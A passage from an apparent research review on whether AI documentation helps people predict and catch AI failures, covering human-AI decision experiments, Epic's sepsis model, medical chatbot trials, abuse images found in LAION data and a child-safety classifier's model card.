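Accuracy figures also influenced some patients much more than others. High accuracy raised trust by 22 points among people who were good at reading health information but by only 11 among those who were not. Willingness to use the device showed a similar gap between people with high and low numeracy. A different format might narrow the numeracy gap, since Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which people who struggle with numbers understood risks better when the risks were written as "3 out of 10" instead of "30%".

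In a second part of the study, patients rated four labels one at a time, and they rated the label easy to understand 84% of the time. Zhu and colleagues did not test this by asking patients what the figures meant, and the flow chart experiment showed that such ratings are an unreliable guide to how much people have understood. The sample was also well educated, with 78% holding at least a bachelor's degree, so the labels might confuse a larger share of patients in general.

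### What the experiments have in common

Participants took about seven minutes on average to complete the confusion matrix experiment and less than ten to read a card or report and write an email. Short, paid sessions could make documents look either more or less useful than they are. A hospital might study a report for weeks and ask the developer questions, while a busy shop owner might give up long before a participant who is paid to finish.

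The systems were also invented or simple. The supermarket checkout, the jewellery chain's cameras and the heart monitor were hypothetical. COMPAS is real, but the experiment reduced its risk scores to two labels, so there were only two kinds of mistake. A chatbot can go wrong in far more ways, and many of its answers are only partly right. None of these experiments gave people the system card of a leading general-purpose model.

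Most importantly, these experiments seldom tested whether readers could find a failure known only to the researchers. The confusion matrix questions had correct answers, but people could find or calculate them all from the table. Boyd's study came closest because it contained deliberate flaws, but the datasheet described two of them, and nobody trained a system to see what errors the flaws would cause.

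A more direct test would use a real model with a known failure mode. For the housing office's transcription tool, researchers could choose 20 recordings, five of which the tool garbles. Those five would all be phone calls in accent B. One group would receive the developer's current model card, another a redesigned card and a third no card. Everyone would then listen to the recordings and mark the ones they expected the tool to get wrong.

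The score would have to count false alarms as well as correct predictions, because someone who marked all 20 recordings would catch all five failures without learning anything about the tool. A person who marked six and caught four would have a much better idea of where it fails. If people with the redesigned card did no better than people without one, the card would not have helped them predict failures, even if they found it clear. Researchers have come closer to this kind of test in experiments that score people's decisions while they use an AI.

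## Experiments on whether disclosure helps people catch or avoid failures

A person can understand a warning about an AI and still accept its wrong answers. Three studies have compared people's decisions or predictions with what an AI got right and wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) warned people about an AI's weaknesses as they used it. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people varying amounts of information and had them choose among good and bad AI systems. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) gave people no documentation and asked them to judge a model from one of its earlier answers.

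### Warnings attached to the cases an AI gets wrong

Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions, plain statements of how a model performs on one kind of input, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images into ten classes, or identifying ten species of bird. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers with descriptions of its weaknesses.

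The AI was a pretence. The researchers scripted its answers so that everyone would see the same number of mistakes among their 30 items.

| Items | Number | AI right | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Weak group 1 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Weak group 2 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| All | 30 | 22 | 73.3% |

For the fake reviews, the weak groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. For the satellite images, they were clouds and glaciers, and meadows and golf courses. For the birds, they were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. The descriptions appeared only on the ten items from the weak groups.

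The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. That would be true if the groups on which the AI did poorly made up about 8% of cases, but in the experiment they made up a third. The participants were thus in the same position as a customer whose cases are harder than those used to calculate a product's published average accuracy.

In the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI with descriptions were more accurate overall than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points for the reviews and 0 to 16 for the birds (95% confidence intervals). But they were not significantly more accurate in either task than people who had the AI without descriptions. That comparison matters more to someone who already has an AI and wants to know whether a warning would help. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the satellite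 task, people were right about 90% of the time on their own, so an AI with 73% accuracy could do little to improve their results.

### Where people corrected the AI and where they did not

The woodpecker results are the best evidence that a description of an AI's mistakes can help people notice them. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. Those who saw the AI's answers did significantly worse because they trusted it. Those who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. A warning that the AI confuses two species gives people a reason to look at the picture again and another answer to consider. There was no significant effect for the wrens.

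The descriptions also made no significant difference for either group of fake reviews that the AI handled poorly. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People working alone judged only 56% of the reviews correctly, barely better than guessing, so rereading a suspicious review would not have helped much.

Participants could also have used the warning by reversing the AI's answers in the two groups where it was usually wrong. Each review was either genuine or fake, so reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. Someone who did this in both weak groups and accepted the AI's other answers would have scored 19 + 3 + 4, or 26 out of 30. The AI alone scored 22, and participants averaged less than that. Few people would think of reversing an AI's answers, and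 the descriptions did not suggest it. Telling participants to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them an accuracy figure.

Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for items without a warning. This is plausible because an AI seems more dependable when its mistakes fall into a few known groups. But the evidence is weak, because people with and without descriptions did not differ significantly in accuracy on the 20 main items. If the effect is real, it helped here because the AI got 19 of those items right. In a real product, it could lead people to trust the AI on cases that nobody has tested.

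People with descriptions did not rate the AI as significantly more or less trustworthy or helpful, so a survey about trust would not have shown the improvement on woodpeckers. People also needed practice. In the review task, the accuracy of those with descriptions rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item, or 18 points from the first item to the last.

Describing a model's known weakness may be useful while the developer works on a better model, because weaknesses can be hard to fix. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews with practitioners who fixed one problem and caused others elsewhere. New training data can also be expensive or hard to find.

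### Warnings that people have to remember

Each warning appeared next to the item it concerned, so participants did not have to find it, remember it or decide whether it applied. Readers of a model card have to do all three. A housing manager who reads in March that a transcription tool handles a certain accent poorly has to remember this when she opens a transcript in June.

Some products could attach warnings automatically. For example, software can count the words and exclamation marks in a review. The bird groups are harder to detect because they depend on the correct species, which a real product would not have. The product could still show the warning whenever the AI answered with one of the two woodpeckers, if the AI mostly confused them with each other.

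People can learn warnings about an AI before they use it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a program that finds groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little, and describes each group in words. People studied the descriptions in a short lesson before they started work. The lesson raised accuracy by 5.2% when people had to detect traffic lights in poor images, but had no effect when they answered questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with a language model's help. Showing people recommendations about when to use the model, without the lesson, made them do worse.

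Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that the MMLU result doesn't separate people's ability to predict the model's failures from their ability to answer the questions. Someone may correctly expect the model to fail at a question and still answer it wrong, because they don't know the answer either. The same problem could explain the fake-review result.

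They therefore repeated the MMLU test with 20 people and asked them only whether they would use the model for each question. After learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting its failures. Those without graduate training in computer science improved more than the others. But the results varied greatly by subject.

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before the lesson | After |
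|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lesson explicitly mentioned nearly all the subjects in which people improved. In the subjects where they got worse, they seem to have applied a description that did not really fit the question. A warning can therefore mislead readers who apply it to the wrong cases, and a model card gives them even less guidance than a lesson.

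The study had no comparison group, and participants answered the same 20 questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried using online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they believed only two of six had understood the task.

Warnings about specific weaknesses may also cover fewer of a better model's errors. Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such kinds, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a warning about it would have left out almost 89% of the model's errors. Both models are now old, and finer categories might reveal more patterns, but short lists of weak subjects are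 likely to become less useful as errors become rarer and more scattered.

### Why sellers might disclose failures, and why many don't

In these experiments, somebody with no product to sell wrote the warnings, but real buyers often depend on the seller, who knows more about the product than they do. In a 1970 paper on the "market for lemons" (bad used cars), the economist George Akerlof described what can go wrong.

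Suppose a good transcription tool is worth £100 to an office and costs £70 to provide, while a bad one is worth £20 and costs £10. If half the tools are bad and the office cannot tell them apart, it will pay at most the average value of £60. Sellers of good tools would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Once the office realises that only bad tools remain, it will pay no more than £20. The office and a seller of a good tool would both have gained from a sale at £80, but they cannot make that deal.

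Economic theory also suggests a solution that needs no regulation. If four tools have error rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and no seller publishes its rate, buyers will expect the average, about 19%. The seller of the best tool therefore gains by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 23% from the other three, so the seller of the 10% tool gains by publishing too, and then the seller of the 20% tool does the same. Only the seller of the worst tool doesn't publish, so buyers can infer that its error rate is the highest.

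This works only if publishing costs nothing, buyers can check the figures, and they treat silence as a bad sign. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that these conditions often fail. Sellers may publish selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make their products harder to compare. Makers of healthier foods often published nutrition information voluntarily while others often did not, and mandatory labels then changed what people bought. Publishing results can also backfire, as when public report cards led some healthcare providers to select their patients differently.

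AI sellers can choose which of hundreds of benchmark scores to publish, and buyers may not treat missing results as a bad sign. Most companies in the 2025 transparency index published no tests of their model's risks at release, so a buyer who rejected those companies would have had few left to choose from. A company may also withhold results because it fears lawsuits rather than because the results are bad.

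### Choosing among ten AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested this theory in an experiment with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 yes-or-no decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was correct and received a new set of ten systems.

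Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Each system had separate ratings for test accuracy and training data quality. Good systems rated highly on both. Bad systems always had poor data, but a third of them had high test accuracy, like a model that does well on a benchmark but fails in practice. The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and whether participants saw no ratings, only the accuracy rating, or both. Only one group saw both ratings, and nine of its ten systems were bad.

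To see what the accuracy rating is worth, take a person with six bad systems to choose from, who would be right 55% of the time on her own. Without ratings, she has a 40% chance of picking a good system, so the answer would be correct with a probability of:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%

She should decide for herself. With ratings, she can ignore the four bad systems that have low accuracy. That leaves the four good ones and two bad ones that look just as accurate. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability, the chance that a highly rated system is good is:

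0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓) = ⅔

The answer would now have a ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 15% = 65% chance of being correct, so she should use the AI. At 30 coins for each correct answer, handing over the decision now has an expected gain of 3 coins instead of an expected loss of 3. The same calculation gives the other figures in the middle columns below. The last column converts the coins that participants actually earned into correct answers.

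| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a correct answer from a random system | From a system with high accuracy | Extra correct answers per ten decisions among people who saw accuracy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Partial disclosure clearly helped when there were three or six bad systems. People who saw the accuracy ratings were significantly less likely to choose a bad system, even when there were nine, though the effect weakened as bad systems became more common.

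The ratings did not significantly change how often people used the AI. Across the groups with no ratings or only accuracy ratings, people handed over about 60% of decisions to the AI when three systems were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. With nine bad systems, someone of average ability should have handed over none, because even a highly rated system would have been right only about a third of the time. The accuracy rating helped people pick the better product but did not help them judge whether it was good enough. Product staff had the same difficulty with benchmark scores.

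Feedback did not make up for the missing information. Participants were told after every decision whether the answer was right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad did not improve significantly. They guessed too high when there were three bad systems and too low when there were six or nine. Recognising individual failures is evidently not enough for people to learn how common failures are.

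### When people knew which system was reliable

The 30 people who saw both ratings could identify the one good system every time. They answered about three more questions in ten correctly than people who saw no ratings. Yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time, and answered the rest themselves. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30.

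Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, but participants' stated willingness to take risks did not explain how much they used the AI. Even when disclosure reveals that a product is reliable, people may rely on it too little. A hospital or office that publishes good results for its AI should not assume that staff will use it where it would help.

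The bad systems were easier to spot than bad products usually are. They answered only 15% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while random guessing would get about half right. The data quality rating also showed exactly which systems were bad, and no published figure about a real product is that informative. Participants had passed a test on what the ratings meant. People who see a vaguer label on a product with subtler flaws will probably benefit less.

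Erlei and colleagues recommend putting short, understandable information next to the AI's advice instead of in separate documents. This fits the woodpecker result. They also favour mandatory labels in a standard format, so that sellers cannot choose which results to show.

### Judging a model from an answer already seen

People often use a chatbot without any warning or rating to guide them, so they try it on one thing and then decide whether to trust it with another. Vafa and colleagues measured how people make that decision. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

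Most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to have one. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted changes more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% versus 32% of the time). This seems reasonable, since failing at something easy is stronger evidence about ability than succeeding at it.

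People still misjudged what the model could do. After Llama-2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got an arithmetic question wrong. After it correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, they expected it to answer an almost identical question correctly, and it failed. These inferences would have been sensible about a person. In a small comparison using chemistry and logic questions, participants predicted other people's answers better than a language model's.

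### Why a stronger model could mislead people more

A model that can do everything another model can, and more, can still do worse on the questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic questions, and it will get them all right. If she sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, she may trust it with all three kinds of question. If she asks equally many of each, it will get a third of them wrong.

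To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's confidence matched each model's answers:

score = (total confidence in its right answers + α × total doubt about its wrong answers) ÷ (number right + α × number wrong)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, doubt is 1 minus confidence, and higher scores are better. α is how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. When α is 1, the score suits someone who uses a model if it seems more than 50% likely to be right, perhaps for party ideas. When α is 99, it suits someone who wants to be 99% sure, perhaps for the dose of a medicine.

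| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B (small) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 (the most capable) | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

At 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested, but at 99% it had the worst. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. GPT-4's good answers led people to expect good answers to other questions, including ones it got wrong.

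The evidence for this reversal is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% is only 0.013, the scores come without margins of error, and the confidence figures are estimates from BERT, not people's direct answers. GPT-4 had the best score at 90%, so the order changed only for extremely cautious users.

The formula also leaves out one of GPT-4's main advantages, which is that it would give a user fewer wrong answers than the other model on the same questions. When α is 99, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, and the formula divides by their number. The score is therefore roughly the average doubt people had about a model's wrong answers, however many there were. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 imply that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of both models. It is sounder to conclude that people were poor at predicting the failures of both weak and strong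 models.

### What later studies add

The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, so their specific mistakes are weak evidence about current products. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the study with newer models. People's habits of generalising may also have changed as chatbots became more familiar, a change Vafa and colleagues anticipate, though related studies have found similar habits.

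People often assume that an AI that is good at one thing is good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju found something similar among 240 people in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reanalyses what appear to be the same data, participants used an AI ten times for each of three tasks: grammar, travel and questions about images. Each time, they found out whether it was right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their experience with one task affected what they expected in the next, although the tasks were unrelated. Within each task, they also changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule would justify.

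A second experiment suggests that people react too weakly to failures even when money is at stake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, that chance would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents, a drop of 6 cents instead of 20. Some people may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, so the drop is more informative than the bids themselves.

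Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams. They expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, but found no significant difference. This result is an average, so it doesn't show whether people learned which diagrams to avoid.

### Which parts of diagnosis the experiments tested

The three main experiments gave people different kinds of help, so they tested different parts of diagnosis.

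| | Predicting failures | Noticing them | Locating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrera and colleagues | Not tested separately, because the warnings gave the AI's accuracy | Better for woodpeckers, no clear change for fake reviews | The warnings did this for people |
| Erlei and colleagues | Better for whole products, but not for deciding whether to use one | Feedback did this for people | Not tested |
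| Vafa and colleagues | Poor for individual questions, without documentation | Researchers marked the answers | Tested only indirectly, through people's guesses about other questions |

People made better predictions when the information they received closely matched the decision they faced. An accuracy rating helped them choose between products, and a lesson about weak subjects helped them decide which questions to give a language model. Seeing one earlier answer was less useful than either. Nobody has yet compared these kinds of help in a single experiment, for example by giving some people a model's scores by subject and others a few of its answers, then asking both groups to predict the same failures.

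Whether people noticed the AI's failures depended on what they could check for themselves. They could look at a woodpecker again, but they had no good way to tell whether a stranger had really stayed in a hotel. Most of these participants had no expertise in the tasks. A doctor or lawyer using AI in their own field might do better because they can check more of its work.

Locating is the least tested of the three, even though users have to do it when the documentation doesn't describe an AI's weaknesses. Mozannar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people tried to put an AI's weak areas into words after seeing examples. Only half did so accurately, and they then made significantly better decisions than the rest. In the bird task, some people who had the AI's answers without descriptions also worked out its weakness. One of them observed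 that it usually got the general type of bird right but could get the exact species wrong.

None of the experiments asked people to explain a failure. In the bird task, the researchers had written the AI's mistakes themselves, so there was no cause to find, and people could correct its answers about woodpeckers without knowing one. Knowing the cause matters more when conditions change. If a real AI confused woodpeckers because the photos were blurred, a birdwatcher who knew this would also doubt its answers about blurred photos of other birds, but would have no reason to if they knew only that it was 20% accurate on woodpeckers.

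## Published figures compared with results in real use

In an experiment, researchers decide what people read and which mistakes the AI makes. Outside experiments, people occasionally compare a developer's published description with how well the product worked or what the dataset contained. Such comparisons exist for a hospital's sepsis alarm, medical chatbots, a collection of image links and a detector of child abuse images.

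A single case can prove that a published figure misled people or left out something important, but not how often that happens, because failures attract more attention than products that work as described. The sepsis case is more informative about frequency than the others because researchers have also tested several other models from the same company.

### What Epic's accuracy figure meant

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

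Epic's documentation reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.8 does not mean that the model catches 80% of sepsis cases or that 80% of its alerts are right, because both of those figures depend on the threshold, the score at which the software alerts staff.

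Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, their figures give the following results.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
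| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. Most of the correct alerts probably added little, because only 183 of the 843 patients correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

The two AUROC figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But hospitals buy early warning systems to find patients with sepsis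 before doctors recognise it.

A later study of about 77,000 patients at the same medical centre showed how much timing matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives three results for the same model.

| Scores included in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| From the whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| From before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
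| From before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection. The model seems to have relied on signs of that suspicion in the records, so it did well once doctors were worried but did hardly better than chance before then.

### What a hospital could have inferred

Epic gave its customers a document about each model, called a model brief. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) examined the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely used models, including the sepsis model. They collected the briefs in March 2021, shortly before the Michigan study appeared. They combined 15 sets of reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items, and four reviewers checked each brief against the list.

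The median brief contained 39% of the items that applied to it. That figure is less bad than it sounds, because 77 of the items appeared in only one of the 15 guidelines, and no developer could easily satisfy all the guidelines. The pattern of omissions is more informative than the percentage.

| Information | Share of briefs that included it |
|---|---|
| Definition of what the model predicts | 100% |
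| AUROC | 100% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% |
| Share of cases the model catches | 42% |
| Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty | 0% |

Fewer than a tenth of the briefs included an analysis of the model's errors, results for combinations of patient groups, or warnings about when to stop using the model.

Every brief defined the predicted outcome, so a sepsis specialist might have asked whether billing records identified sepsis reliably and at what point in a patient's stay Epic had measured accuracy. Those questions could have led a hospital to test the model before relying on it. But nobody could have predicted from an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model would miss two-thirds of cases at Michigan. A doctor on the ward would also have had trouble noticing the missed cases, because they produce no alert. The researchers needed thousands of records and a separate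 way of deciding who had had sepsis to find them.

The briefs were also hard for outsiders to examine. McKnight's Senior Living quotes the Michigan researchers criticizing "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents" that may not reflect how models perform in practice.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the study's researchers had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. A higher threshold would have produced fewer, but it would have missed even more patients. The article also mentions a study of 11,500 patients that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis. An inaccurate alarm could still help if it made staff more alert to sepsis, although the reduction might also reflect other changes in patients' care.

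Since January 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive model they supply, including details of any tests on outside data. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider cut in its rules for such software, and it took comments until February 2026. HTI-1 doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so a hospital still needs someone who would recognise a problem like Epic's definition of sepsis.

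### Whether Epic's other figures held up

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside tests of Epic's models. For five models, at least two studies had results that could be combined.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Combined AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
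| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figures were close to the outside results for two models and much too high for the other three. None was lower than the outside result, which suggests that buyers should expect some drop, but they could not have told from the figures alone which models would do much worse. The sepsis model's AUROC also ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 between hospitals, so even an independent average would have been an unreliable guide to its performance at any one hospital.

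Some of the gaps arose because the patients were different. The end-of-life model's AUROC was 0.71 and 0.73 in the two studies that covered only cancer patients, and 0.82 in the third, which covered more than 200,000 older adults. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A cancer hospital that knew this could have predicted that the model would do worse there.

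Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and its published figures for this version matched results in real use more closely than those for the first. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

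The improved AUROC is still of little use for estimating how much work a hospital should expect. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

The 60% figure also excludes people who developed sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count by then, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to leave them out. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave advance warning of about 42% of the total. A hospital that wants an alarm for its emergency department would need to know about the exclusion as well as the accuracy.

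### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

A chatbot depends on what the patient tells it, whereas a warning system uses medical records. By 2025, language models had scored nearly perfectly on medical licensing exams. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether members of the public could benefit from the models' medical knowledge.

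A randomised trial with 1,298 participants in the UK used ten medical scenarios. Participants imagined having the symptoms described, then tried to name a condition that could explain them and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

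| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, and others received the right suggestion among several but did not pick it. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people described their symptoms in similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

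A licensing exam could not reveal these problems because each question already contains the relevant facts. The exam may be a valid test of medical knowledge, but it is a poor test of how well a chatbot helps patients. A careful reader could have inferred that something was missing by comparing an exam question with the message a worried person might type, but could not have estimated the gap between exam scores and results with real patients. The researchers found that even tests in which another AI played the patient did not predict how real people would do.

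Unlike most other studies of AI documentation and benchmarks, the trial measured ordinary users' decisions. However, the participants were not ill, and a person in pain might describe symptoms more fully than someone who has read about them, or might panic and describe them worse. The three models also date from 2024 and are far behind those available in late 2026, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. A newer model may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which a new trial with members of the public could establish but a higher exam score would not.

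### Abuse images in the LAION datasets

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes lists of links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers have used these lists to train many image models. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links, included links to child sexual abuse images. Other specialists confirmed more than 1,000 of them.

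Thiel could not legally search for abuse images by looking at them, so he used scores from LAION's own software to find the images most likely to be explicit. He then compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and a Canadian child protection centre helped verify the matches. An ordinary user of the dataset could not have repeated this work, because access to the fingerprints is restricted.

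*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, by Brooks, Huang and Mace, examined the card of a popular model trained on LAION data. The card warned that the dataset was "uncurated" and that its links could lead to "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". It also said that LAION's safety filter greatly reduced the chance of seeing harmful images but could not rule it out. A careful reader could have inferred that illegal images might be present, since they exist on the web and nobody had checked the links by hand. But the same warning would have been appropriate for a dataset containing only violent or pornographic images. The original datasheet questions might not have produced a better answer, because they ask whether a dataset contains offensive material, which the warning already answers.

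More specific documentation was possible. Brooks and colleagues describe a check of 3,000 image and caption pairs in which LAION's filter correctly tagged only four of the 12 harmful ones. They date this check after the 2023 investigation, but the page they cite is from August 2021 and concerns an earlier dataset of 400 million pairs. If the sample was representative, the filter missed roughly a million harmful pairs in that dataset. This estimate is rough, and "harmful" covers much more than child abuse, but it would have given a developer a better reason to investigate than a general warning.

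LAION could also have stated whether it had checked the links against fingerprints of known abuse images. If it had not, a child protection organisation could have offered to check them before developers trained models on the data.

Brooks and colleagues found that in autumn 2024, after the discovery of the abuse images was published, the model's card still didn't mention them or link to the investigation. People downloaded the model more than a million times that September.

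### How a published error rate can help a child-safety team

Websites find child abuse images mainly by comparing uploads with the fingerprints of known images, as Thiel did, or by using a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a new image is to show abuse. Very few companies offer such classifiers, and until recently none had published a model card for one.

Without a model card, a website's safety team may not know how a classifier for child abuse images works. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, explain that some developers train their models on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The combined method can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or there is no obvious nudity. A team that knew which method it was buying could predict this failure,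 but sellers usually don't say. François and colleagues report that organisations often give up on these tools because they cannot evaluate them.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier, which approved organisations can use for free. The card covers how the classifier's results change with the threshold. A team would need such figures if, for example, people uploaded a million images a day to a website, 100 of which showed abuse, and one reviewer could check 200 a day.

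| Threshold | Abuse images caught | Other images flagged | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 6 |
| High | 75 | 100 | 43% | 1 |

The team can now decide whether finding 15 more abuse images a day is worth five more reviewers. If it has only two reviewers, the low threshold would leave more than 600 flagged images unchecked every day. The developer cannot make this decision for every customer, because websites differ in staffing and in how many abuse images people upload.

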